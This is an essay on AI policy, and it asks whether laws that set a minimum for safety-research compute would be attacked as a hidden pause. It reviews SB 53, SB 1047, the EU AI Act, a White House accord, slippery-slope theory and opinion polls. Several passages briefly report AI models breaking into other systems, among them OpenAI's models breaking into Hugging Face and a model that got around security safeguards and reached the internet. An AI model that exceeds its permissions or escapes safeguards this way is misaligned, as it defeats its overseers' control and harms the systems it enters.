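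Sacks's advice also has a legal problem. He told the companies to agree not to build superintelligence and opposed any exemption from antitrust law. About a week later, the lawsuit alleged that they had illegally agreed to slow down. A company that slows down alone does not run this risk, and companies that meet a spending minimum set by law very likely do not either, because they would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with each other.

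## How have governments treated spending floors?

No legislature appears to have set a legal minimum for safety spending, though such a law would probably protect companies from an antitrust suit. Lawmakers have instead required developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and some have also required outside audits. Complying with these requirements costs money, but none of them sets how much a company must spend on safety research.

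### What the laws require

California's SB 53 (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, 2025) is the model for the other American laws. Its main duties fall on companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report serious incidents within 15 days. The law does not set a minimum for safety research, limit how much compute a company may use, let the state hold back a model, or require companies to disclose how they divide their compute.

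SB 53 does give a company a way to bind itself, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and California can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. If OpenAI had written its 2023 promise of 20 percent into such a framework, breaking the promise might have been illegal. But the fine would have been a weak deterrent, because a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute can free $1 billion worth of chips for other work by falling ten percentage points short of a floor. The company could also lawfully lower its promise by publishing the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

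New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, compared the two bills while New York's awaited the governor's decision. Both required safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection. New York's bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. By November 2026 the maximum first fine was $1 million, according to the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds yearly independent audits from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster called a first for a state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, credits California with inspiring the New York and Illinois laws. Published summaries of those two laws mention no minimum share for safety research.

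The European Union's AI Act sets its default threshold at 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. Developers above it must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the EU's 2025 code of practice, which explains how to meet these duties, managers should give the people responsible for those risks appropriate staff, money and compute. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a spending rule, but it contains no number. A company that puts 4 percent of its compute into safety could call that appropriate, and a regulator who disagreed would have to argue about the particular risks. The Act also goes further than SB 53 by letting the European Commission make a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

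### The bill that California's governor vetoed

SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, was much stricter than SB 53. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and the bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance, and a new state board would have issued guidance and rules. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to find out whether customers meant to train such a model. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat offence.

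California's SB 1047 set no minimum for safety spending, but it could have slowed AI. It would have delayed some models if the required steps took longer than a company's usual checks, and its ban could have stopped others altogether. None of this was concealed, since the ban was in the bill's text. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also opens with a statement from current and former AI company employees warning of possible human extinction. The state Senate had by then passed the bill 32 to 1.

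*California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that much of Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, opposed the bill. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that such rules should be made at the federal level. Developers of open models feared liability for what others did with copies they could no longer control. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill well-intentioned but ill informed. These critics expected a slowdown, but they mostly treated it as a flaw in the bill rather than its hidden purpose.

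Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of the danger they posed. Newsom (2024) wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether the model was used in a high-risk setting. He worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement" and wanted rules based on more evidence.

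Newsom did not accuse anyone of wanting to stop AI. He, too, called the bill "well-intentioned", and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He rejected the argument that California should leave the matter to the federal government. Of the usual objections, he raised only the harm to innovation, and did not mention open models or the cost of compliance. He also complained that the bill left out smaller models, which someone who feared a hidden pause probably would not have done.

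The veto message is only modest evidence that the charge of a hidden slowdown played no part. It is a public explanation, and a governor has reasons to be polite about a bill from his own party. Newsom could have written the same message even if a lobbyist had privately persuaded him that the bill's supporters wanted a pause.

### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom sought advice on regulating frontier models from a group of experts led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and the Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener built much of its advice into SB 53. His new bill kept the safety plans, the whistleblower protections, the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a proposed public computing centre called CalCompute. It dropped the state board, the shutdown requirement, the ban on releasing dangerous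 models and the checks on customers who rent computing power.

Legislators then narrowed the bill further to satisfy opponents. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the strictest duties from $100 million to $500 million, and let companies report the risks of internal models confidentially to the state instead of publishing their assessments. Concerns about cost, secrecy and liability explain these changes at least as well as fear of a slowdown, which cannot easily explain all of them because an audit that starts in 2030 cannot delay a model in 2026.

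The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups also wrote that SB 53 exposed trade secrets, rewrote whistleblower law for a single industry and could lead to a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They wanted the bill to cover small developers of powerful models as well, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. They warned that unclear duties could chill innovation, but in the extracts printed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they did not accuse the sponsors of wanting to slow AI down.

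Anyone who wanted to make that accusation could have pointed to the committee's list of registered supporters. It includes the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a pause in 2023, and AI Futures Project, which has since called for one. Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, exactly a year after the veto. So support from pause advocates does not necessarily keep a bill from becoming law, at least when the bill contains nothing that could hold back a model.

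Wiener seems to have taken the worry about progress seriously. When he announced the wider version of his bill in 2025, he said that California also needed to "accelerate" AI development and open it to more people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. He was referring, at least in part, to CalCompute, which had also been in SB 1047 and had changed less than the way it was presented. This is the best sign in the California record that the fear of a slowdown influenced a safety bill, though it concerns the charge that rules hold back progress, not the charge that their backers secretly want to.

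Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows how little the bill required of leading companies. Anthropic said the bill would write into law what it and many other frontier companies already did, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. A one-third spending floor would have required Anthropic to change much more.

### The White House accord

The federal government relied mainly on agreements with the companies. In May 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed agreements to evaluate models before release, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. According to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, a presidential order in June called for a voluntary framework covering the most capable models, and the administration finished the framework in early August but did not publish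 it.

The most prominent agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. It has four layers of oversight. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, with special attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this work and receives everyone's reports.

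Companies must also ensure their models do not break into other systems. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) linked this requirement to the break-ins that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

*Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the accord's wording. The wording it reports sets no minimum for safety research and no limit on how fast companies may develop AI, although the meeting followed suggestions from the companies' own leaders that they should slow down. A company could comply whether it put 4 percent or 25 percent of its compute into safety, because the auditors check whether its controls work, not how much it spends on research.

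Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means no court will enforce it. The signatories added that it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. People who disagreed about pacing could therefore all welcome it. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

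The accord contained no dates. In October Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its members also include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). In early December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which are set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene its board committee.

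These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release a more capable model the next day, before the auditor had examined anything. The deadlines therefore put some pressure on the safety work without delaying model releases.

Trump's statements that autumn explain why the accord would not address the pace of AI development. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On the day of the accord he promised not to "stifle" AI. He told reporters that he might set up a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). By 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*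 (2026) reported. This went against the request employees had made in July for international work on pacing.

His tone softened in November, but his policy changed little. Reuters reported that he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He objected to strong regulation in general, so a compulsory floor would be hard to reconcile with his position even if it delayed nothing.

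### Congress and OpenAI's request

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require the government to test the most advanced models before companies could deploy them. It would also create a voluntary system for reporting incidents (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). A compulsory test can delay a release if it takes long enough or the model fails.

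By September, a bill from the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune seemed to have better prospects. People who spoke to Gold for *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) called it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. Five days later, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described Senate talks about a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary would be able to demand proof that a company was taking those steps.

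A duty of care could affect budgets indirectly. A company that spent almost nothing on safety research would find it harder to show that its precautions were reasonable, and an official might come to treat some share, say 10 percent, as a sign of good faith. But a company could also satisfy the duty with strong security and careful testing while spending little on safety research.

OpenAI also sought federal rules. In June it published a blueprint for them, which appeared alongside a draft Great American AI Act from the representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint included a "reverse federalism" that would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. Stanciuc reported that in September OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules, including safety evaluations before a model's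 release, before it adjourned.

This was a large change for a company that had fought SB 1047 two years earlier. The break-in by its own models in July gave OpenAI a good reason to reconsider. It also had a commercial reason, since a single national rule is cheaper to follow than many state ones. OpenAI didn't need to ask for a spending minimum for either reason, and after its 20 percent pledge it had little reason to draw attention to one.

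The dispute over who should regulate AI had already divided Congress in 2025, when Cruz proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. StateScoop reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported him and said a national standard would free companies from "anti-innovation politicians". That remark is closer to an official attack on lawmakers' motives than anything Newsom wrote. The Senate rejected the proposal 99 to 1, partly because many members wanted states to be able to protect children and artists.

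No known federal bill would require a minimum share of spending to go to AI safety. One may still exist, since many bills in Congress go unreported and even specialists' lists are selective. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), for example, by its own account omits some AI bills.

### Budgets and delays

The measures can be compared by whether they set a minimum for safety research and whether they can hold back a model.

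| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Minimum for safety research | Power to hold back a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | No | Yes, by banning unreasonably risky releases |
| California SB 53 | In force | No | No |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | In effect from January 2027 | None reported | None reported |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force | No, only "appropriate" resources | Yes, by restricting or withdrawing a model |
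| US export controls on two Anthropic models | Imposed in June 2026, since lifted | No | Yes |
| Secure AI Development Act | Proposed | None reported | Yes, until the government has tested it |
| Senate duty of care | Under discussion | None reported | Unclear |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No | No |

None of these measures sets a minimum for safety research, and none has slowing AI as its stated purpose. The American laws and agreements that succeeded mostly let companies decide how much to spend and when to release a model. The main exception is the administration's use of export controls against Anthropic, which it imposed through trade law, without a vote in Congress, while the president was promising not to hold AI back. Europe is also an exception, because its legislators openly gave regulators the power to take a model off the market.

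No legislature is known to have voted on a spending floor, so there is no vote to suggest that legislators see floors as a hidden pause. The only close comparison is between California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, and SB 53, which was signed. The bills differed in their audits, fines, liability, regulator and treatment of dangerous models. SB 53 also had Anthropic's support and followed a year of new evidence and the work of the governor's own expert group. Nobody can tell from one pair of bills which of these differences decided the result.

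The lack of floors also has simpler causes. The one-third proposal of 2023 was an appeal, not a draft law. AI Futures Project published its detailed proposal in August 2026, after California, New York and Illinois had acted. Legislators also lack the information to set a floor of, for example, 10 percent. They would need to know what counts as safety research and how much of it companies already do, and SB 53 doesn't require companies to report either.

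Suspicion could still have had an effect without leaving a public record. A sponsor who expected opponents to call a floor a backdoor pause might have left it out of the first draft. To show this, researchers would need an early draft that contained a floor, or a letter from a lobbyist or legislator that gave a hidden pause as the reason for removing it. A vote on two similar bills, only one of which had a floor, would also help if legislators explained their choice.

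## Does suspicion of a hidden motive reduce support?

Without such a vote, the best evidence comes from legal theory, psychology experiments and opinion polls. The legal theory shows that a legislator who likes a spending floor can still have good reason to vote against it. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, uses the term "slippery slope" for any case in which adopting a measure you like makes others more likely to adopt one you dislike. This can happen even if a sensible person could draw a line between the two measures, because other people will decide where the line goes.

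Suppose a legislator values a safety research floor at *a*, would lose *b* from a pause, and thinks the floor raises the chance of a pause by *p*. She should vote against the floor if

*a* < *p* × *b*

Suppose the floor is worth 10 to her (*a*) and a pause would lose her 200 (*b*). If the floor makes a pause 2 percentage points more likely, her expected loss is 2 percent of 200, or 4. That is less than 10, so she should vote for the floor. If it makes a pause 10 points more likely, her expected loss is 20, and she should vote against it. She breaks even at 5 points. *p* is only the increase in the chance of a pause, so if she expects a 30 percent chance without the floor and 32 percent with it, *p* is 2 percent.

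Her beliefs about the sponsor's motives can raise her estimate of *p* above that threshold. Suppose she thinks *p* is 2 percent if he only wants safer products, but 10 percent if he wants a pause, since he would then draft the rules to cause one and later try to raise the required spending percentage. If *q* is the chance that he wants a pause, her estimate of *p* is 2 + 8*q* percent, which exceeds 5 percent when *q* exceeds 37.5 percent. So she can reasonably vote no even if she thinks he is probably sincere.

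Volokh calls a similar rule of thumb the "ad hominem heuristic". People who follow it oppose even small proposals from groups that also want bigger ones, unless the small proposal is clearly very good. He thinks this is more rational than it sounds.

In this calculation, a sponsor gains nothing by being honest about wanting a pause. If he says he wants one, *q* is 100 percent and the legislator votes no, so he has a reason to hide his aim and she has a reason to distrust his denials. The effect is reversed for a legislator who would welcome a pause. If a pause were worth 50 to her, a floor that made one 10 percentage points more likely would be worth 15 instead of 10, and the critics' charge would be a reason to vote yes.

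### How a first measure leads to a second

In an example from Volokh, a city considers putting video cameras on street lamps. Twenty percent of voters want no cameras, 20 percent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 percent want cameras with it. But 30 percent of each of the last two groups think cameras cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would get 42 percent of the vote and fail, while plain cameras would get 56 percent and pass. Once the city has paid for the cameras, the cost objection disappears, and face recognition passes with 60 percent. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance, but the people who wanted plain cameras get the result they like least.

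The compute records that a spending floor requires could likewise make a pause cheaper to enforce. A legislator who had rejected a pause as unenforceable might then find it practical.

Volokh lists other routes from a first measure to a second. People may ignore a series of small changes, a victory may give one side momentum, and a law may shift political power. A spending floor could shift power by creating more jobs for safety researchers, who might then lobby for a higher floor. Volokh's main example is gun registration leading to confiscation. He finds only two routes fairly plausible in that case, and both make confiscation easier to carry out. He also notes that the founder of the group that became Handgun Control, Inc. openly described registration as a step towards prohibition. A few pause advocates similarly describe a floor as a precedent.

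A law can also change attitudes. Volokh argues in *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* that people often take a law's existence as a sign that the reasons they perceive for it are sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. If Congress passed a spending floor to make AI products safer, the public might conclude that safety research deserves money, which is a poor argument for a pause. Hiding the goal of a pause would therefore weaken one of the ways the floor could lead to one.

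Passing a spending floor doesn't always make a pause more likely. If opinions stay fixed and nobody thinks a floor alone is worse than both a pause and no floor, moderates can vote with pause advocates to pass the floor, then with the floor's opponents to block a pause. A floor could even make a pause less likely if the research prevented an accident that would have led to one.

A sponsor's promise to go no further is weak reassurance. Volokh's *Slippery Slope Arguments* quotes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who said in 1993 that there was no "slippery slope" from her commission's concern about cigarette machines to a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in all public places, including restaurants and taverns. The first step may not have caused the second, since attitudes to smoking were changing across the country.

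### When people doubt a problem because they dislike the cure

The calculation above assumes that people estimate *p* calmly, which they may not. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) describes four studies on whether people doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. Three were about the environment and one was about crime.

Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) describes the climate experiment, in which participants read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century and then considered a policy response. Among Republicans, 22 percent accepted the forecast when the response was regulation, such as a carbon tax, and 55 percent did when it relied on the free market. The choice of policy made no difference to Democrats. Liberals showed the same pattern on crime. According to Bangor Daily News'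 *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), they worried much more about violent intruders if they heard that gun control would reduce such violence than if they heard it would increase it.

A gap of 33 points is very large for a change of policy in a short text. The researchers said that larger samples would give a clearer picture, and it is uncertain how much of the gap a much larger study would find. The climate experiment also measured belief in the problem rather than suspicion of whoever proposed the solution. Still, it suggests another way the hidden pause charge could reduce support. A legislator who comes to see a floor as a pause may start to doubt that AI is dangerous, and so value the floor less. If its value to her falls from 10 to 6, she will reject it once *p* passes 3 percent instead of 5.

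Experiments on suspected motives have found milder effects. The psychologist Steven Fein published several in 1996. In such experiments, people typically read an essay and judge what its author really thinks. They tend to take the essay as his true opinion, even when they know someone else chose which side he argued. But when they have reason to suspect he wrote it to please someone powerful, they think harder about his reasons and hold back from judging his opinion.

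If legislators behaved like those readers, the charge of a hidden pause would make them discount the sponsor's speech and study the bill. That scrutiny would hurt a vague spending minimum more than a well-drafted one. But legislators may respond differently because, unlike people judging a stranger's essay, they have party leaders and donors to consider.

### Survey experiments on AI rules

No known survey experiment tests a minimum spending rule, and none appears to present the same AI rule to one group as safety spending and to another as slowing AI down, though a few are similar.

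For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. They showed people pairs of imaginary AI rules and asked which they preferred. The rules varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. People chose rules that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than rules that put innovation first, about four times the effect of either other feature. The preference for safety was especially strong in Britain, Germany and the United States. A stated safety purpose is therefore an advantage with the public. The experiment doesn't show how much of that advantage a sponsor would lose if people stopped believing the stated purpose.

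A poll by the AI Policy Institute gives a rough estimate of how much support a safety policy might lose if voters saw it as a pause. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the institute asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78 percent to 8. A ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, which is effectively a pause, beat no regulation by 63 percent to 17. Support was therefore 15 points lower for the pause than for the standards, and the lead over no regulation fell from 70 points to a still large 46.

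This comparison probably overstates how much a label reduces support, because the two policies are different. It could also understate the effect of the critics' charge, since nobody in the poll had reason to feel deceived. When voters had to choose between standards and the ban, they preferred standards by 66 percent to 21. A critic who convinced them that a spending floor was really a ban could therefore significantly reduce support for the floor if a milder safety rule was also on offer.

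Arguments about a pause seem to change few minds. In April 2023 the polling company YouGov asked three groups of Americans about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 58 percent in the group given no introduction, 61 percent in the group given the case for a pause, and 60 percent in the group given the case for and against.

Who the speaker is may matter more. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how focus groups of conservatives and liberals responded to messages in July and August. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, and convinced liberals fairly well, but not conservatives. The second replaced those warnings with an account of how OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and was much more persuasive. But Engagious also changed other parts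 of the script, so the difference doesn't prove that conservatives distrusted the three men.

The same focus groups supported six specific rules, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about an AI catastrophe. Conservatives were more receptive to specific rules than to "more regulation" in general. This is mildly encouraging for a spending minimum, which is a very specific rule.

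The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* reports another test with named speakers. Voters agreed more with statements by Pope Leo XIV and the Republican senator Josh Hawley than with one by the investor Marc Andreessen. Each speaker's statement was different, though, so the test can't show how much of the gap in agreement was due to the speaker rather than the statement.

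Campaigners also have to choose which motive to mention. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk had the least in every demographic group. A campaigner who wants a pause to prevent extinction therefore has a good tactical reason to talk about children instead. Doing so could be ordinary persuasion, but it creates the gap between motive and message that critics complain about.

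### What people think about the speed of AI

In late September, AP-NORC asked 2,140 American adults about the speed of AI development in the United States for *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that 64 percent said "too fast" and only 8 percent said "too slow". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and a May poll by YouGov (2026) had similar results. Gallup, Fox News and the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about policy as well as speed.

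| Poll | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | Too fast, about right or too slow | 71%, 27% and 2% |
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | Too quickly, about the right pace, too slowly or not sure | 63%, 19%, 2% and 16% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% and 20% |
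| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove safety | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% and 9% |

None of these polls asked about a required minimum for safety research. Gallup came closest because it asked whether people would accept slower development in exchange for safety rules, and 80 percent said they would, including 79 percent of Republicans. The Future of Life Institute's result deserves more caution because the institute campaigns for a pause, but it is close to that of the AI Policy Institute's poll, in which 63 percent preferred a temporary ban to no regulation.

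Competition with China does not seem to reverse these views. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found in April that most voters would choose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it.

People can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, and they may mean different things by it. A truck driver who fears for his job, for example, may care little whether a company's research budget goes to capability or safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults put a high priority on keeping AI under human control, and about as many put a high priority on protecting workers. About half did so for technological innovation. A minimum for safety spending that takes its compute from customers could respond to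 the concern about human control without doing anything to protect workers.

The gap between the parties may also be growing. In May, YouGov found that 77 percent of Democrats and 68 percent of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. A similar YouGov poll around the start of June found 71 and 66 percent, and an AP-NORC poll for September found 76 and 54 percent. The pollsters and wording differ, so this may not be a real trend, but by September President Trump had dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax.

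*How New Issues Become Polarized*, a study of legislators in the early years of AI policy, found broad support in both parties and attributed the chance for joint action partly to the parties not yet having settled positions. If slowing AI becomes a Democratic cause, calling a spending floor a hidden pause will lose it more Republican votes than it would now.

### Distrust without opposition

People can distrust a proposal's backers and still want the proposal. In June 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,690 adults about rules that AI companies had suggested for themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 43 percent thought the proposals mainly served the companies, while 9 percent thought they mainly protected the public. But 89 percent wanted companies to publish the results of their safety tests. Even if the 11 percent who opposed this were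 all suspicious of the companies' motives, at least 32 percent of adults were both suspicious and in favour, which is about three-quarters of the suspicious group.

The Verasight poll is limited because it did not present the publishing rule as an industry proposal, and because it measured suspicion of self-interest rather than of a secret wish to stop AI. But people also commonly distrust others who might propose AI rules. AP-NORC found that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports widespread doubt about government policy. If support for a rule depended heavily on trust in whoever proposed it, it would be hard to explain why large majorities support AI rules.

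Studies that measure trust directly have produced different results. Lundgren and Tallberg found that neither trust in government nor trust in technology companies significantly predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans, with questions about slowing AI or banning some of it. People who trusted the government more were more supportive of regulation, and people who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of restrictions. Trust may matter more for strict measures than for regulation in general. If so, a small spending floor would lose little support because of distrust, but it would lose more if opponents convinced people it was a pause.

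### Officials, investors and companies

Public support has so far done little to get compulsory rules adopted. In 2024, according to the University of Maryland, 81 percent of Americans wanted the government to test AI programs before use, and 77 percent wanted it to audit programs already in use. The figures were almost the same in 2025, but Congress still hasn't required either tests or audits. A few officials often make the decision, as when California's governor vetoed SB 1047, and they could be more sensitive than voters to the charge of a hidden pause.

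There is a little evidence that officials favor AI safety less strongly than the public does. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, a lot of education and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than everyone else. Officials tend to come from this group. Trump opposes strong regulation even though 67 percent of adults disapprove of how he handles AI. But his stated objections are to regulation and to falling behind China, and they would apply to a spending minimum even if its sponsor had no hidden motive.

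Suspicion of a hidden pause does not clearly reduce support among investors, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its voluntary delays. But one morning's trading is little evidence of how investors would react to a mandatory minimum for safety spending.

Companies have more reason to worry about what a floor might lead to. The floor takes the same number of chips whatever anyone calls it, but the risk of a later pause is an extra cost. Take a company worth $1 trillion that would lose a fifth of its value in a pause. If a floor made a pause one percentage point more likely, the company's expected loss would be $2 billion, the same amount as moving 20 percent of a $10 billion annual compute budget to safety research. A company could therefore oppose even a 5 percent floor, which might not change its spending, because of who proposed it.

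Researchers could test the effect on the public fairly cheaply with a survey. They could describe the same 10 percent floor to everyone, but vary whether the sponsor had called for a pause and whether the text called the floor safety spending or a way to slow AI. The survey would then ask separately about trust in the sponsor and support for the floor. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in support from 70 to 65 percent, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each of the four groups, or 5,600 in all. Congress, with 535 voting members, is too small for an experiment of that size.

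## Can a floor be designed so that the charge loses its force?

A sponsor can draft a bill without waiting for such a survey. She can choose the percentage, where the chips come from, how long the law lasts and who checks compliance, though she can't control what opponents suspect. The charge is that a floor slows AI, that its backers want it to, and that they hide this. Each choice can weaken part of that charge, but most also give up some of the safety the floor was meant to provide.

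### Starting near 5 percent

AI Futures Project would start near 5 percent because little would go wrong if companies spent all of it on capability research. The company in the earlier example has 60 units of compute in capability research, 5 in safety research and 35 serving customers. If its 5 safety units actually went to capability research, it would have 65 units working on capability. With compute tripling every year, that would put it less than a month ahead. If the company met a 25 percent floor by taking compute from serving customers, and used all 25 units for capability research, it would have 85 units working on capability and be almost four months ahead.

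A 5 percent floor would hardly slow anyone, either. Anthropic's safety research takes around 4 percent of its total compute. A company that uses 4 of every 100 units of compute for safety research and 61 for capability research could meet the floor by moving one unit, which would set its capability research compute back by about five days. Anthropic's figure covers only 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). A law should average spending over a longer period, since one large training run could push a company below the minimum for a week.

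The low start answers the claim about speed, but it funds very little new safety research. It also doesn't settle doubts about motives, because AI Futures Project has published its plan to go from 5 percent to 25. A sponsor could name in advance the evidence that would justify an increase. For instance, the trial could measure how much safety research adds to capability. AI Futures Project currently assumes it adds a fifth as much as capability research does. The trial could also show whether other companies used the published findings and whether customers paid more.

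### Whose chips to take

Legislators could require companies to take the extra safety compute from the compute that serves customers, which in Gan's model leaves the date of every new capability unchanged. This is the most direct answer to the claim that a floor slows AI, but it is hard to put into law because nobody can observe how a company would have divided its chips without the floor. Legislators would need to estimate that division from something they can observe, such as the share of chips that went to capability research the year before.

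But a rule that capability research must keep its old share would forbid companies from choosing to slow down. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that Anthropic has put off training its next model until at least January, and that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. It would be perverse for a safety law to penalize such delays.

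A rule could instead tie the minimum to sales, requiring, say, one hour of safety research for every three hours spent serving customers. The example company could then keep its 60 units in capability research, cut the units serving customers from 35 to 30, and raise safety research to 10. But a company that stopped selling and put everything into training would not have to do any safety research, however dangerous its models were.

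A milder rule seems better, one that lets companies take the chips from wherever they like but requires them to disclose any cut to capability research made in order to comply. This wouldn't guarantee that AI progress keeps its speed, but at 5 percent the possible delay is small. The sponsor should also leave out any minimum for customers, because AI Futures Project's 70 percent customer minimum turns its 25 percent safety floor into a severe slowdown.

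### Ceilings, expiry dates and triggers

A ceiling, an expiry date and a requirement for a fresh vote before any increase all limit what a floor can turn into. Including them is some evidence that a sponsor doesn't want a pause, since one who did would be reluctant to accept such limits. They should also lower the risk that the floor leads to a pause, a risk that a wary legislator has to weigh against the floor's value.

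An expiry date also limits the delay. Suppose the example company has to meet a 10 percent floor for three years and takes all 5 extra units from capability research. By Gan's formula, it is about 23 days behind when the law expires. Capability research then gets its full share back while the company's compute keeps tripling, and a year later the delay has shrunk to about 13 days.

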